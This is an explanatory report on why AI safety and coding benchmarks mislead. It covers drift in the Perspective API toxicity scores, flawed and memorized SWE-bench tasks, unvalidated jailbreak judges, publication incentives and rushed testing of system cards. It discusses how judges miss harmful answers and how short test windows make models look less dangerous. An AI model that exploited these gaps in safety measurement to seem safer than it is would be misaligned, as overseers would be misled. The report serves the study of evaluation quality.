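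The second team can settle the matter by scoring the first team's answers with the new judge, if the first team published them. Otherwise it has to run the old defence again, which may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. Using the old classifier avoids this work, but each team that does so adds another result that people can only compare with results from the same classifier. Switching then takes more work for the next team, so a tool can stay in use long after people know about its faults.

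*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) collects similar accounts of how benchmarks become standard. It reviews about 100 critiques published between 2014 and 2024. The researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but do not speak for the Commission. They found the critiques by starting from well-known ones and following citations, so the review cannot show how common each problem is. It is more useful for explaining how the problems arise.

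Developers often introduce a benchmark together with a new model, and if the model becomes popular, people cite the benchmark too, which can make it a standard. The developers may have chosen it for convenience and never expected anyone else to rely on it. An extreme example is the Lena picture, a standard test image in computer vision that comes from the centrefold of a 1972 issue of *Playboy*. According to the most credible account, researchers used it because someone happened to walk in with the magazine when they needed a picture.

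Newer benchmarks have difficulty displacing established ones. Eriksson and colleagues mention a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority became widely used. They also note that most papers introducing benchmarks come from machine learning, where researchers mainly want to compare methods. Such a paper may be excellent for comparing methods and collect many citations, even though its data are a poor guide to harm in, say, a criminal court. They therefore warn regulators against relying on citation counts to decide which benchmarks to trust.

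*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and hallucination. Two doctoral researchers spent more than 220 hours testing the code of the 27 benchmarks that had made it public, and the team compared the results with how often other papers cited each benchmark. Benchmarks by prominent authors had more citations, as did those whose code ran as supplied. Better-written code made no measurable difference to citations, and prominent authors did not write better code than others.

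This is a correlation in a small group, and tidy code doesn't make a measurement valid. Convenience and a well-known name are weak grounds for trusting a safety score, though it is reasonable to prefer a benchmark that runs. The study gives no sign that users favor benchmarks developed with care in less visible ways.

Benchmarks also reuse material from one another. Bean and colleagues report that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some material from earlier ones (another passage gives 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and human exams combined), and that 12.3% used only material from data sets that were easy to get. A mislabelled question or badly chosen prompt can therefore end up in several benchmarks that look independent, which makes their agreement seem more reassuring than it should.

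According to Desai and colleagues, the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models is often the accuracy score from the bias test BBQ, which tracks reasoning better than bias. The score may remain in use partly because a company that dropped it would lose the comparison with its earlier models and with its competitors' models.

### Perspective API, a tool that kept changing

Google's Perspective API rates how toxic text is from 0 to 1. Its main users have been publishers and online platforms that moderate comments. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that may drive people out of a discussion, which suits moderation. Researchers adopted it for a different purpose, measuring how often language models produce toxic text. They give a model the beginning of a sentence, let the model continue it, and use Perspective to rate the continuation.

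The sentences usually come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 taken from the web and published in 2020 with Perspective's ratings attached. Perspective's operators kept retraining its model to correct weaknesses and biases. They told users that they could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the old texts with Perspective to test how this had affected published results. In each row below, the text is identical and only the date of scoring differs.

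| | Published result | Same text scored again in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in RealToxicityPrompts rated toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Share of toxic continuations by OpenAI's text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| That model's place among 37 models (1st is least toxic) | 35th | 23rd |
| Average worst-case toxicity with UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity | 33.2% | 23.6% |

The number of toxic prompts fell by nearly half (46% by these counts, 49% in the paper's text). The second and third rows come from HELM, a public comparison of language models that was then about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of its 37 models. Twenty-four models changed rank, some only because others had moved past them, but the least toxic models hardly moved.

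If someone had entered text-curie-001 in HELM a second time, under a new name and with exactly the same output, the copy would have scored 9.0% against the original's 10.7%. It would have looked 16% less toxic and ranked well ahead of the original.

Perspective's toxicity scores usually fell from one version to the next, so comparing a new method with older published results gave the new method an unfair advantage. UDDIA's published comparison, for example, took the rival methods' results from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods with the same version, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in the published comparison.

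The prompts' old ratings also distorted results. Researchers report results separately for toxic and harmless prompts, and they usually sort the prompts by their 2020 ratings. By 2023, Perspective no longer rated about 10,000 of the "toxic" prompts as toxic. Because models tend to continue mild prompts mildly, these prompts lowered the models' measured toxicity in the category meant to provoke toxic responses. Once Pozzobon and colleagues had rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity on toxic prompts went up again.

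Nobody labelled the texts by hand in this study, so it does not show which version of Perspective was more accurate. The newer version may well have been better. If so, the operators improved the tool but made its new scores incomparable with earlier ones. Keeping the old version would have avoided this but left the errors in place.

A researcher can avoid the problem by rescoring all the texts with the current version, but only while the service is running. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will run until December 31, 2026, and its operators will not help users move directly to a replacement. Researchers who kept their texts can rescore them with another tool, but those who lost them will have old scores that they cannot compare with new ones.

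### SWE-bench Verified, a test that stayed the same

SWE-bench Verified had the opposite problem because its tasks stayed fixed while the models changed. It is a coding benchmark and does not test safety directly. Each task gives a model the unrepaired code from a real open-source project and a description of the problem. The model has to change the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model has not seen.

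OpenAI also used the benchmark as evidence about how dangerous its models were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as part of the work on the company's safety framework. In that framework, the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

SWE-bench Verified also started out with far more checking than most benchmarks get. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained tasks that no model could fairly be expected to solve. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently, and kept 500. Olivia Watkins, one of two OpenAI research staff interviewed in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, says almost a hundred engineers took part.

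By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes how it looked into whether the models or the tasks were to blame. The company audited 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

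- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task could only be passed by a model that gave a new function the name `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If all 82 were impossible, an honest solver could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already within three points of that.

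Some models' training data also included the answers. The tasks come from popular public software, which many AI developers use for training. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly attributed it to a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

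Researchers had known about this danger for years. Eriksson and colleagues mention a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to a programming competition site before September 5, 2021, but solved none of those added later.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI. Watkins explained that its tasks were harder and more varied and that the models seemed to remember far less of them. OpenAI had thus checked the replacement for leaked answers, but it had not yet given the tests the kind of audit that had just led it to drop SWE-bench Verified.

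The day after the announcement, an outsider's post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with help from Claude. It found that many of the tests barely checked the feature in question. In one case, the programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and later corrected this, but the benchmark used the tests from before the correction, so a model that did the task properly would fail.

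In its own audit in July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of five engineers per task found 249. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they could not find faults the filter had missed.

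The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tests were too easy, and in other cases the models may have guessed an unstated requirement. Models may also have copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the software's recorded history.

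Other organisations had meanwhile started to rely on the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track SWE-Bench Pro scores to "ground AI safety discussions".

### The case for shared tools

People who defend shared tools can admit that most are flawed and still argue that nobody can compare results without a common measure. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the scenarios HELM considers central, and some well-known models had no test in common. Widespread use also helps reveal a tool's faults. Gao and Mu could examine the HarmBench classifier because it was publicly available, whereas a company's private grader rarely gets such scrutiny.

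Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI who worked on SWE-bench Verified, defends the benchmark in the interview with Latent Space. She thinks it was strong when it appeared, that the industry learned a lot from it, and that it stopped being useful only when scores got high.

Arithmetic supports her. Suppose that 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible and the other 418 are sound. A model that solves 30% of the sound tasks scores 25%, and one that solves half of them scores 42%. Both scores are too low, but they rank the models correctly. With much stronger models, the ranking can be wrong. A model that solves 98% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones scores 82%. Another that solves only 94% of the sound tasks, but passes 31 flawed ones because it memorized the answers, scores 85% and ranks higher despite being worse at programming.

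A shared tool with known flaws can support comparisons as long as its errors affect everything being compared about equally. SWE-bench Verified roughly met this condition while scores were low and models had memorised little. Perspective did not meet it when people compared scores from different years, and the studies of judges show that judges' errors often differ between models and between attacks.

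Studies that name the same benchmark may not be running the same test. Only 39% of the benchmarks in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* had code that ran without changes, and users who repair the code differently may get different results. Even with SWE-bench Verified, the research organisation Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks for its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also made major changes to its harness in February 2026.

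The coding benchmarks partly support the idea that use reveals faults. Watkins says that an unfair test is much easier to spot with a very good attempt at the task in hand, and in 2024 there were no such attempts. But it still took a year and a half to find the flaws in a benchmark that the whole industry was watching. OpenAI also looked only at tasks that a model often failed, which tends to reveal tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. The outsider who examined SWE-Bench Pro chose tasks at random and found many with lenient tests. That warning was public for more than four months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

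Researchers who used Perspective each got a plausible score, but a single score could not show that the previous year's version would have given a different one. The change became visible only when a team scored the same texts twice. The ratings also could not be checked against anything like a working program, because people disagree about what is toxic.

Most safety measurements are more like Perspective than like a coding test. An unfair coding test lowers a model's score, which gives the developer a reason to find out what went wrong. A judge that overlooks harmful answers makes the model look safer, so there is no disappointing score to prompt an investigation.

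## How deadlines and publication rewards discourage validation

A team with a new jailbreak can find out how often its judge errs by having people label some of the answers. If two people both label the same 500 answers and each spend about three minutes per answer, the work takes about 50 hours in total.

### What a check costs and what it earns

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. At the price Souly and colleagues paid, 500 labels would cost about $920. Two people working on nothing else would each need more than three days to produce them, and someone also has to write the labelling instructions beforehand and settle disagreements afterwards.

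Even then, the team has only a rough estimate. If half of the 500 answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of those, the estimate of its recall has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If only 50 are harmful, the margin is about eight points. Judges also err differently on different models and attacks, so a paper that runs five attacks on four models has 20 combinations to check. Checking 100 answers for each combination takes 200 hours.

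Most of this work comes up shortly before a deadline. NeurIPS is one of the three main machine learning conferences, along with ICML and ICLR, and its *Call For Papers 2026* set May 6 as the deadline for full papers. A team that thought of the check in late April would have had to drop something else to run it, perhaps a fifth target model. If it skipped the deadline, it would have waited more than four months for ICLR. Authors could still get feedback on their ICLR drafts in mid-September, according to *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026). By then another group might have published a similar attack.

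The team spends 50 hours on labeling for perhaps one sentence in the methods section, and it puts its main result at risk. Suppose its attack has a reported success rate of 53%, and the best earlier attack, scored by the same judge, has 48%. If the judge errs as the HarmBench classifier did in Gao's test, the new attack's true rate is 45% and the earlier attack's is about 39%. But if the team publishes its corrected 45% next to the uncorrected 48%, it appears to have made no progress. To compare the attacks fairly, the team also has to label the earlier attack's answers, which takes another 50 hours and is possible only if those answers still exist.

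The deadline alone can't explain a missing check in the final paper. NeurIPS announced its 2026 decisions 20 weeks after the deadline, and ICLR lets authors update their manuscripts during review. Either period is long enough to label 500 answers. But the paper's main number is already in the abstract, and a team that finds the number is too high has to tell the people deciding on its paper.

### A model in which nobody cheats

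Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, asked whether research methods could get worse even if every scientist was honest. They simulated 100 laboratories on a computer. Each lab has a level of effort between 1 and 100, which stands for all the care it takes to avoid false results. Careful labs work more slowly, so at each step of the simulation they are less likely to begin a study:

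chance of beginning a study = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

Each new study tests a hypothesis, and one hypothesis in ten is true. A lab's power is its chance of recognising a true hypothesis, here 0.8. Labs also "confirm" some false hypotheses, and careless labs do so more often:

false-positive rate = power ÷ (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Journals in the simulation publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The formulas give these averages for a lab that tests only new hypotheses for 100 steps:

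| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies begun | 62 | 76 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Papers published | 8 | 20 | 68 |
| Share of those papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% | 88% |

After each step, the simulation draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws ten again, and the one that has earned the most from publishing founds a new lab, which copies its parent's effort with an occasional small random change. Labs that happen to take a little less care publish more and so have more successors, even though no lab decides to cut corners. All the labs started at an effort of 75, and over a million steps selection steadily favoured lower effort while the share of false discoveries rose.

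Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, under conditions that should have helped careful labs. Journals accepted every replication, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the original paper. Effort fell more slowly, but it reached its minimum even when half of all studies were replications.

A simpler version with only careful and careless labs shows why. With enough replication, the careful labs scored higher on average, but some careless labs escaped being caught and got the highest scores. The top scorers start new labs, so a few lucky careless labs can matter more than the average.

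The simulation contained an error. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version programmed from the written description without looking at the original code. In the original, labs inherited a tendency to replicate but never acted on it. With this corrected, nearly all studies became replications for a while, because even a careless replication was certain to be published. Once effort had fallen far enough, testing new hypotheses became more rewarding again, and careless work prevailed as before. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed the error in a correction to their paper and kept their conclusions. The error had gone uncorrected for seven years in a much-cited paper, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have found it.

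A simulation can show that a mechanism would work, but not that it explains what happened. To get evidence from real research, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite five decades of complaints. That fits their theory, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that large studies cost too much.

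### Where AI safety research departs from the model

Smaldino and McElreath believe their conclusion holds if either negative results are harder to publish or less effort means more output. The table suggests that most of the advantage of low effort comes from extra false positives and only a little from speed. When effort drops from 75 to 15, a lab begins 22% more studies, but the share of its studies that come out positive more than doubles, from 12.5% to 26%. If AI safety is similar, cheaper labelling would help less than one might hope, because validation would still put the headline result at risk.

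Negative results have some outlets in AI research. NeurIPS invites analyses of the limitations of existing methods, and the paper that compared judges to a coin flip appeared at ICML. A team that shows a popular tool is wrong can therefore earn a full publication, whereas the simulation gives a replication half the value of a new result. Still, an attack that rarely works makes a weak paper. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites a study of registered reports, which journals accept based on the research plan before any results exist. These papers had far more negative results than the literature in general, which suggests that many negative results normally go unreported.

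Replication is easier in AI safety but catches fewer errors. Anyone with the code can rerun an attack in about a day, but rerunning it with the same judge gives the same inflated success rate. Only relabelling the answers reveals the error. The penalty for being wrong is also much milder than in the simulation. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) cites evidence that papers that fail to replicate tend to be cited more than those that replicate.

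The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Most jailbreaks work to some extent, and a bad judge gives wrong results about how well they work and which one works best. In the simulation, methods spread only when a lab founds another lab. In AI research a judge can spread much faster, since anyone can download it and cite the paper it came from.

Smaldino and McElreath add that career success rarely depends only on how much a researcher publishes, and that in some fields the esteem of colleagues may be enough to keep standards up. They did not test how sensitive their results were to every parameter value they chose.

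### Which mistakes each author has reason to find

In the simulation, everyone gains from positive results, but in safety research the result that helps depends on the paper. A high attack success rate makes a paper about an attack look better, while a low rate does the same for a paper about a defence. Developers also benefit from low measured risk.

Attackers and teams with a new defence each have a reason to look for only one kind of mistake by the judge. Attackers want to find harmful answers that the judge missed, because counting those raises their success rate. They have less reason to look for false flags, which are harmless answers the judge marked as harmful. A team with a new defence has good reason to look for false flags, because they can hide most of what its defence achieves, but less reason to look for missed harmful answers, which make the defence look better.

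Published results can be biased even if judges' errors average out to zero and every team reports its results honestly. Suppose half of all judges overstate attack success rates by ten points, half understate them by ten points, and each team checks its judge only when the result disappoints it. Teams testing their own attacks investigate and correct the rates that are too low but publish the ones that are too high, so the average published attack appears five points stronger than it is. Teams testing their own defenses correct the high rates and publish the low ones, so the average defended model appears five points safer than it is.

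Psychologists use the term "questionable research practices" for choices that bias a result but fall short of fraud, such as leaving out experiments that did not work or choosing the analysis after seeing the data. The equivalent in AI safety measurement would be to try several judges and report the one that gives the most welcome figure. If five judges are right on average but their errors have a standard deviation of about five points, the highest of their five figures will typically be about six points too high. The choice could matter far more with judges that differ as much as the four in Gao's test.

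Critics also benefit from certain results. People who introduce a new judge gain if the old one does badly, and a paper on unreliable judges gets more attention if the judges are very unreliable.

These predictions are based on what people stand to gain, and individual teams can act against them. Huang and colleagues were promoting an attack, yet they filtered out some answers that their judge had wrongly flagged as successes, which can only have lowered their success rate. A proper test of the predictions would require relabelling answers from many attack and defence papers and comparing the direction of the errors.

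### More papers and new limits

Researchers are certainly producing more papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025. The other two big conferences have grown even faster since, and so has STOC, a smaller conference on theoretical computer science:

| Submissions | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
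| ICML | 12,107 | 24,661 | not yet known |
| ICLR | about 12,000 | 19,525 | about 60,000 |
| STOC | about 800 | about 800 | 1,665 |

The exact 2026 figures come from ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026). ICML's 2025 figure comes from a forum post, CSPaper's *ICML 2025 Review Controversies Spark Academic Debate*. The rounded figures, including the 60,000 for ICLR, come from STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The 1,665 figure is the number of submissions on STOC's public list.

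The preprint server arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris (2026) calls a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October. The blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that the limit applies only to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns. One month of data is too little to tell how many papers the limit kept out.

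Conferences have also limited how many papers each author can submit. STOC allows five and requires a video of an author explaining the work. It also posts every submission publicly, partly so that authors submit complete papers instead of "unfinished drafts rushed to meet the deadline". ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, allows 20 per author and five as first author. ICLR also set a limit of 20, but fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded that number the year before.

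A tight limit on submissions could make validation more attractive. An author who already has five papers for STOC, the maximum, can't gain anything there from a sixth and might as well spend the time improving those five. The limit doesn't affect authors who submit only one or two papers.

The counts do not show how many of these papers include checks of their measurements, and the growth has causes other than career pressure. More people have joined the field, and ICLR's program chairs say that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to do much of the research. Those tools may still make validation look like a larger addition to the work. If a paper takes 1,000 hours, a 50-hour check adds 5%. If AI cuts the rest of the work to 300 hours but people still do the labelling for the check, the same check adds 17%.

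### Evidence that pressure is the cause

Much of the evidence that pressure is to blame is testimony. ICLR's chairs write that competition for jobs makes even established researchers feel they must use AI to publish much more. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", many papers with small variations on one theme. The critiques that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed often blame commercial and competitive pressure for an excessive focus on top scores. Program chairs see thousands of papers, so their impressions deserve some weight, but their comments are about quantity and general quality, and none of them counted unvalidated judges.

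Some quantitative evidence comes from social science, a neighbouring field. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers in eight of its leading journals for uses of language models as measuring tools. They found 50 such tasks in 27 papers, and for eight of the tasks the researchers reported no validation at all. Some papers validated one task but not another. In one, a team had a model label headlines for four concepts but validated only the labels for the concept that mattered most to its argument. The team knew how to validate a measurement, so Desai, Card and Jacobs suggest that skipping validation may be a matter of priority.

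Their review also found that when researchers compared the language model's labels with those of an off-the-shelf program, they usually had not checked that program on their own task (six tasks out of eight). When they had built or adapted the comparison tool themselves, they had checked it in all seven tasks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people save their effort for the parts of a study they feel responsible for.

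In these journals, 42 of the 50 tasks had some validation, compared with 53% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, most of them from conferences with fixed deadlines. The gap may not be due to deadlines, even though journals take papers all year round, because the two reviews asked different questions about different kinds of paper, and social scientists have a much longer tradition of worrying about measurement. The journals' checks were also often limited. In 28 of the 42 validated tasks, researchers looked at only one kind of validity, and one check covered 50 posts out of 68,000.

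Some authors may simply not notice that validation is missing. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which had an earlier trial at ICML, gives authors automated comments before they submit. Andreas and colleagues report that 31% of survey respondents with experimental results said the comments had led them to run new experiments. The respondents may have been the keenest authors, and the new experiments were not necessarily validation. Even so, many were willing to do more work shortly before a deadline once the tool had pointed out a gap.

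None of these studies compares similar papers written with and without a deadline, or follows the same researchers as the pressure on them changes. It is reasonable to believe that pressure discourages validation, but we cannot tell from this evidence how many of the missing checks it explains.

### When quick work is good enough

Publishing quickly is valuable because models change every few months. A team that spends the summer validating its judge may end up with a careful measurement of a model nobody uses any more. A rough paper in May might have prompted the developer to fix the model's weakness, and other researchers could have corrected the measurement later.

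Publishing before measuring the error rates of the judge that labels a model's answers is reasonable when the claim does not depend on the attack's success rate. To show that an attack can get usable instructions for a weapon out of a model, a team needs only one such answer and an expert who can confirm that it would work. Quick publication also does little harm when the readers are specialists who treat the success rate as provisional, particularly if the team releases the answers so that others can relabel them.

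The argument is weaker for numbers that other people will compare or build on, because a judge may stay in use long after the models in the original paper are gone. Some readers also cannot tell a provisional figure from a solid one. ICLR's chairs note that peer review makes research more credible to non-experts, who have to make policy and business decisions without being able to assess it themselves.

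Most teams could find five hours to check a judge in the week before a deadline. In that time, one person can read 100 flagged answers and estimate the judge's precision to within about ten percentage points. This check would not find harmful answers that the judge failed to flag, but it would have exposed the judge whose flags Schwinn and colleagues found to be mostly wrong.

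## How release schedules shape the numbers in system cards

In the weeks before a launch deadline, an AI developer finishes training the model, tests it, writes the system card and prepares the product. A late change to the model can make earlier test results out of date. The finished card may contain dozens of scores that several teams produced on different versions of the model.

### Choosing which version to test

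Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, at intervals during training. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes testing the final release candidate and several snapshots that had gone through safety training. It also tested "helpful-only" snapshots, which had no harmlessness training or safeguards. Testers need these because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them.

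Some snapshots did better on tests about weapons and others on tests of hacking or working independently, so Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot achieved in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. If the last stage of training makes the model slightly worse at biology, the assessment still reflects the better version. The assessment can still understate the model's capabilities if the last stage makes it more capable than every snapshot tested before it.

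The same rule would not work for refusal rates, since an earlier snapshot may have a higher or lower refusal rate than the released model. Testers have to measure it on the final version, which exists only shortly before launch. Most of the other results in the Opus 4.6 card come from the final version.

Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity teams and a new team called Takeoff Intel ran the dangerous-capability tests and wrote a report, which another internal team then criticised. Anthropic ran all the tests in the card except those for which the card names outside testers.

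Outside testers may get an early version of a model or the final one, and both have drawbacks. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints still in development, while OpenAI maintained that they were nearly identical to the final models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that until recently outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. They then had the right model but little time to test it.

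A developer can reduce the problem by giving testers an early checkpoint for the slow tests and repeating the quick ones on the final checkpoint. Outsiders would still have to trust that the two checkpoints are similar. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would make late changes detectable. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. Any change to the weights would change the hash, so the developer could not pass off a changed model as the tested one.

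### Lost runs and changed methods

Many of these tests are long computing jobs, and some crash. The researcher who wrote OpenAI's post on the flaws in SWE-bench Verified describes what might happen just before a launch. A team plans ten trials of a test, and infrastructure problems invalidate three. Everyone else at the company is ready to launch, so the team reports an average over five trials instead of rerunning the test. This is an illustration from someone who knows the work, and nobody has counted how often it happens.

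Losing trials at random does little harm. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model might always pass 350, always fail 50 and pass each of the other 100 half the time, for an average score of 80%. With ten trials per task, the margin of error from chance is about 0.6 points, and with five it is about 0.9.

The lost trials matter much more if they crashed for a reason related to the result. In a hacking test, for example, successful attempts may take the longest, and long attempts may crash more often. If a model succeeds in one of seven surviving attempts and would have succeeded in all three that crashed, the team reports 14% when the true figure is 40%. The team can check whether the crashed attempts had been running longer than the others before dropping them.

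Methods also change from one release to the next. The same researcher compared how three companies ran SWE-bench Verified:

| Models | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks, with tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, no planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently as for Claude 4, average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on, average of 25 trials |
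| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 tasks, average of 4 trials where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, average of 10 trials |

The Opus 4.6 card's summary table lists 80.8% for Opus 4.6, 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2's score covers OpenAI's usual 477 tasks, the model passed about 382 of them. Depending on its results on the other 23, its score on all 500 tasks could be from 76.3% to 80.9%, so Opus 4.6 could be 4.5 points ahead or no better. Testers may have a practical reason to leave tasks out. Epoch AI, for example, uses only tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure.

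The near tie between the two Claude models is also hard to interpret, because Opus 4.5 apparently worked without reasoning, while Opus 4.6 used as much as it could. The scores therefore do not show how the models would compare under the same conditions.

Scores on MCP-Atlas, which tests how well models use outside software tools, suggest how much the effort setting can matter. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5%, behind Opus 4.5 (62.3%) and GPT-5.2 (60.6%). At the next lower setting it scored 62.7%, ahead of both. To its credit, Anthropic put the lower figure in the table and the higher one in a footnote. Anthropic also found that telling Opus 4.6 to test its work and use tools "ideally more than 100 times" raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 81.4%, moving it ahead of Opus 4.5.

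Changing the number of trials is fairly harmless when the score is an average, because it affects only the margin of error. It matters more when a task counts as solved after one success in several tries. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 tries at each. A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 tries, but only a 65% chance in 10. If a developer cut the number of tries from 30 to 10, the same model could look much less dangerous.

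The tests also change. Several safeguard tests in the Opus 4.6 card were new because models were close to the top score on the older ones. The Opus 4.8 card included cybersecurity benchmarks that Anthropic had never used in a system card. It makes sense to replace a test that every model passes, since it can't distinguish between them. But a new test has no track record, and its makers may have had little time to check it before the launch. Running the previous model on the new test would at least show whether a difference in scores comes from the model.

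### Days where there had been months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the new approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

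They also described tests that OpenAI had left out. The company had committed to building special versions of its models to test whether someone could misuse them, for instance to develop biological weapons. Building these versions takes custom data sets, additional training and outside experts, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard required the additional training and that it documented its methods openly.

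Six months is not an ideal yardstick, because GPT-4's testers had to work out many of their methods as they went along, while their successors could start with existing tests. It is more troubling that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities two months into the work, according to the same reporting, which Windows Central repeats. Better tools might now find such capabilities within days, but nobody can assume that they would.

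The complaints had spread by July 2026. Some testers told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share one connection to the model with other groups, and its usage cap made large tests impossible in the time available.

Suppose a team wants to give a model 100 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The developer caps usage at 400,000 tokens a minute, shared equally between this team and three others, so the test would take about 14 days. If the launch is five days away, the team has time for only about three attempts at each task. For a task the model can do one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one success is 65% with ten attempts but only 27% with three.

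Testers need time to learn how to get the best performance from a model, so rushed testing tends to make the model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. In one of Anthropic's own automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one. Outside testers with a few days and a usage cap are unlikely to find an improvement like that.

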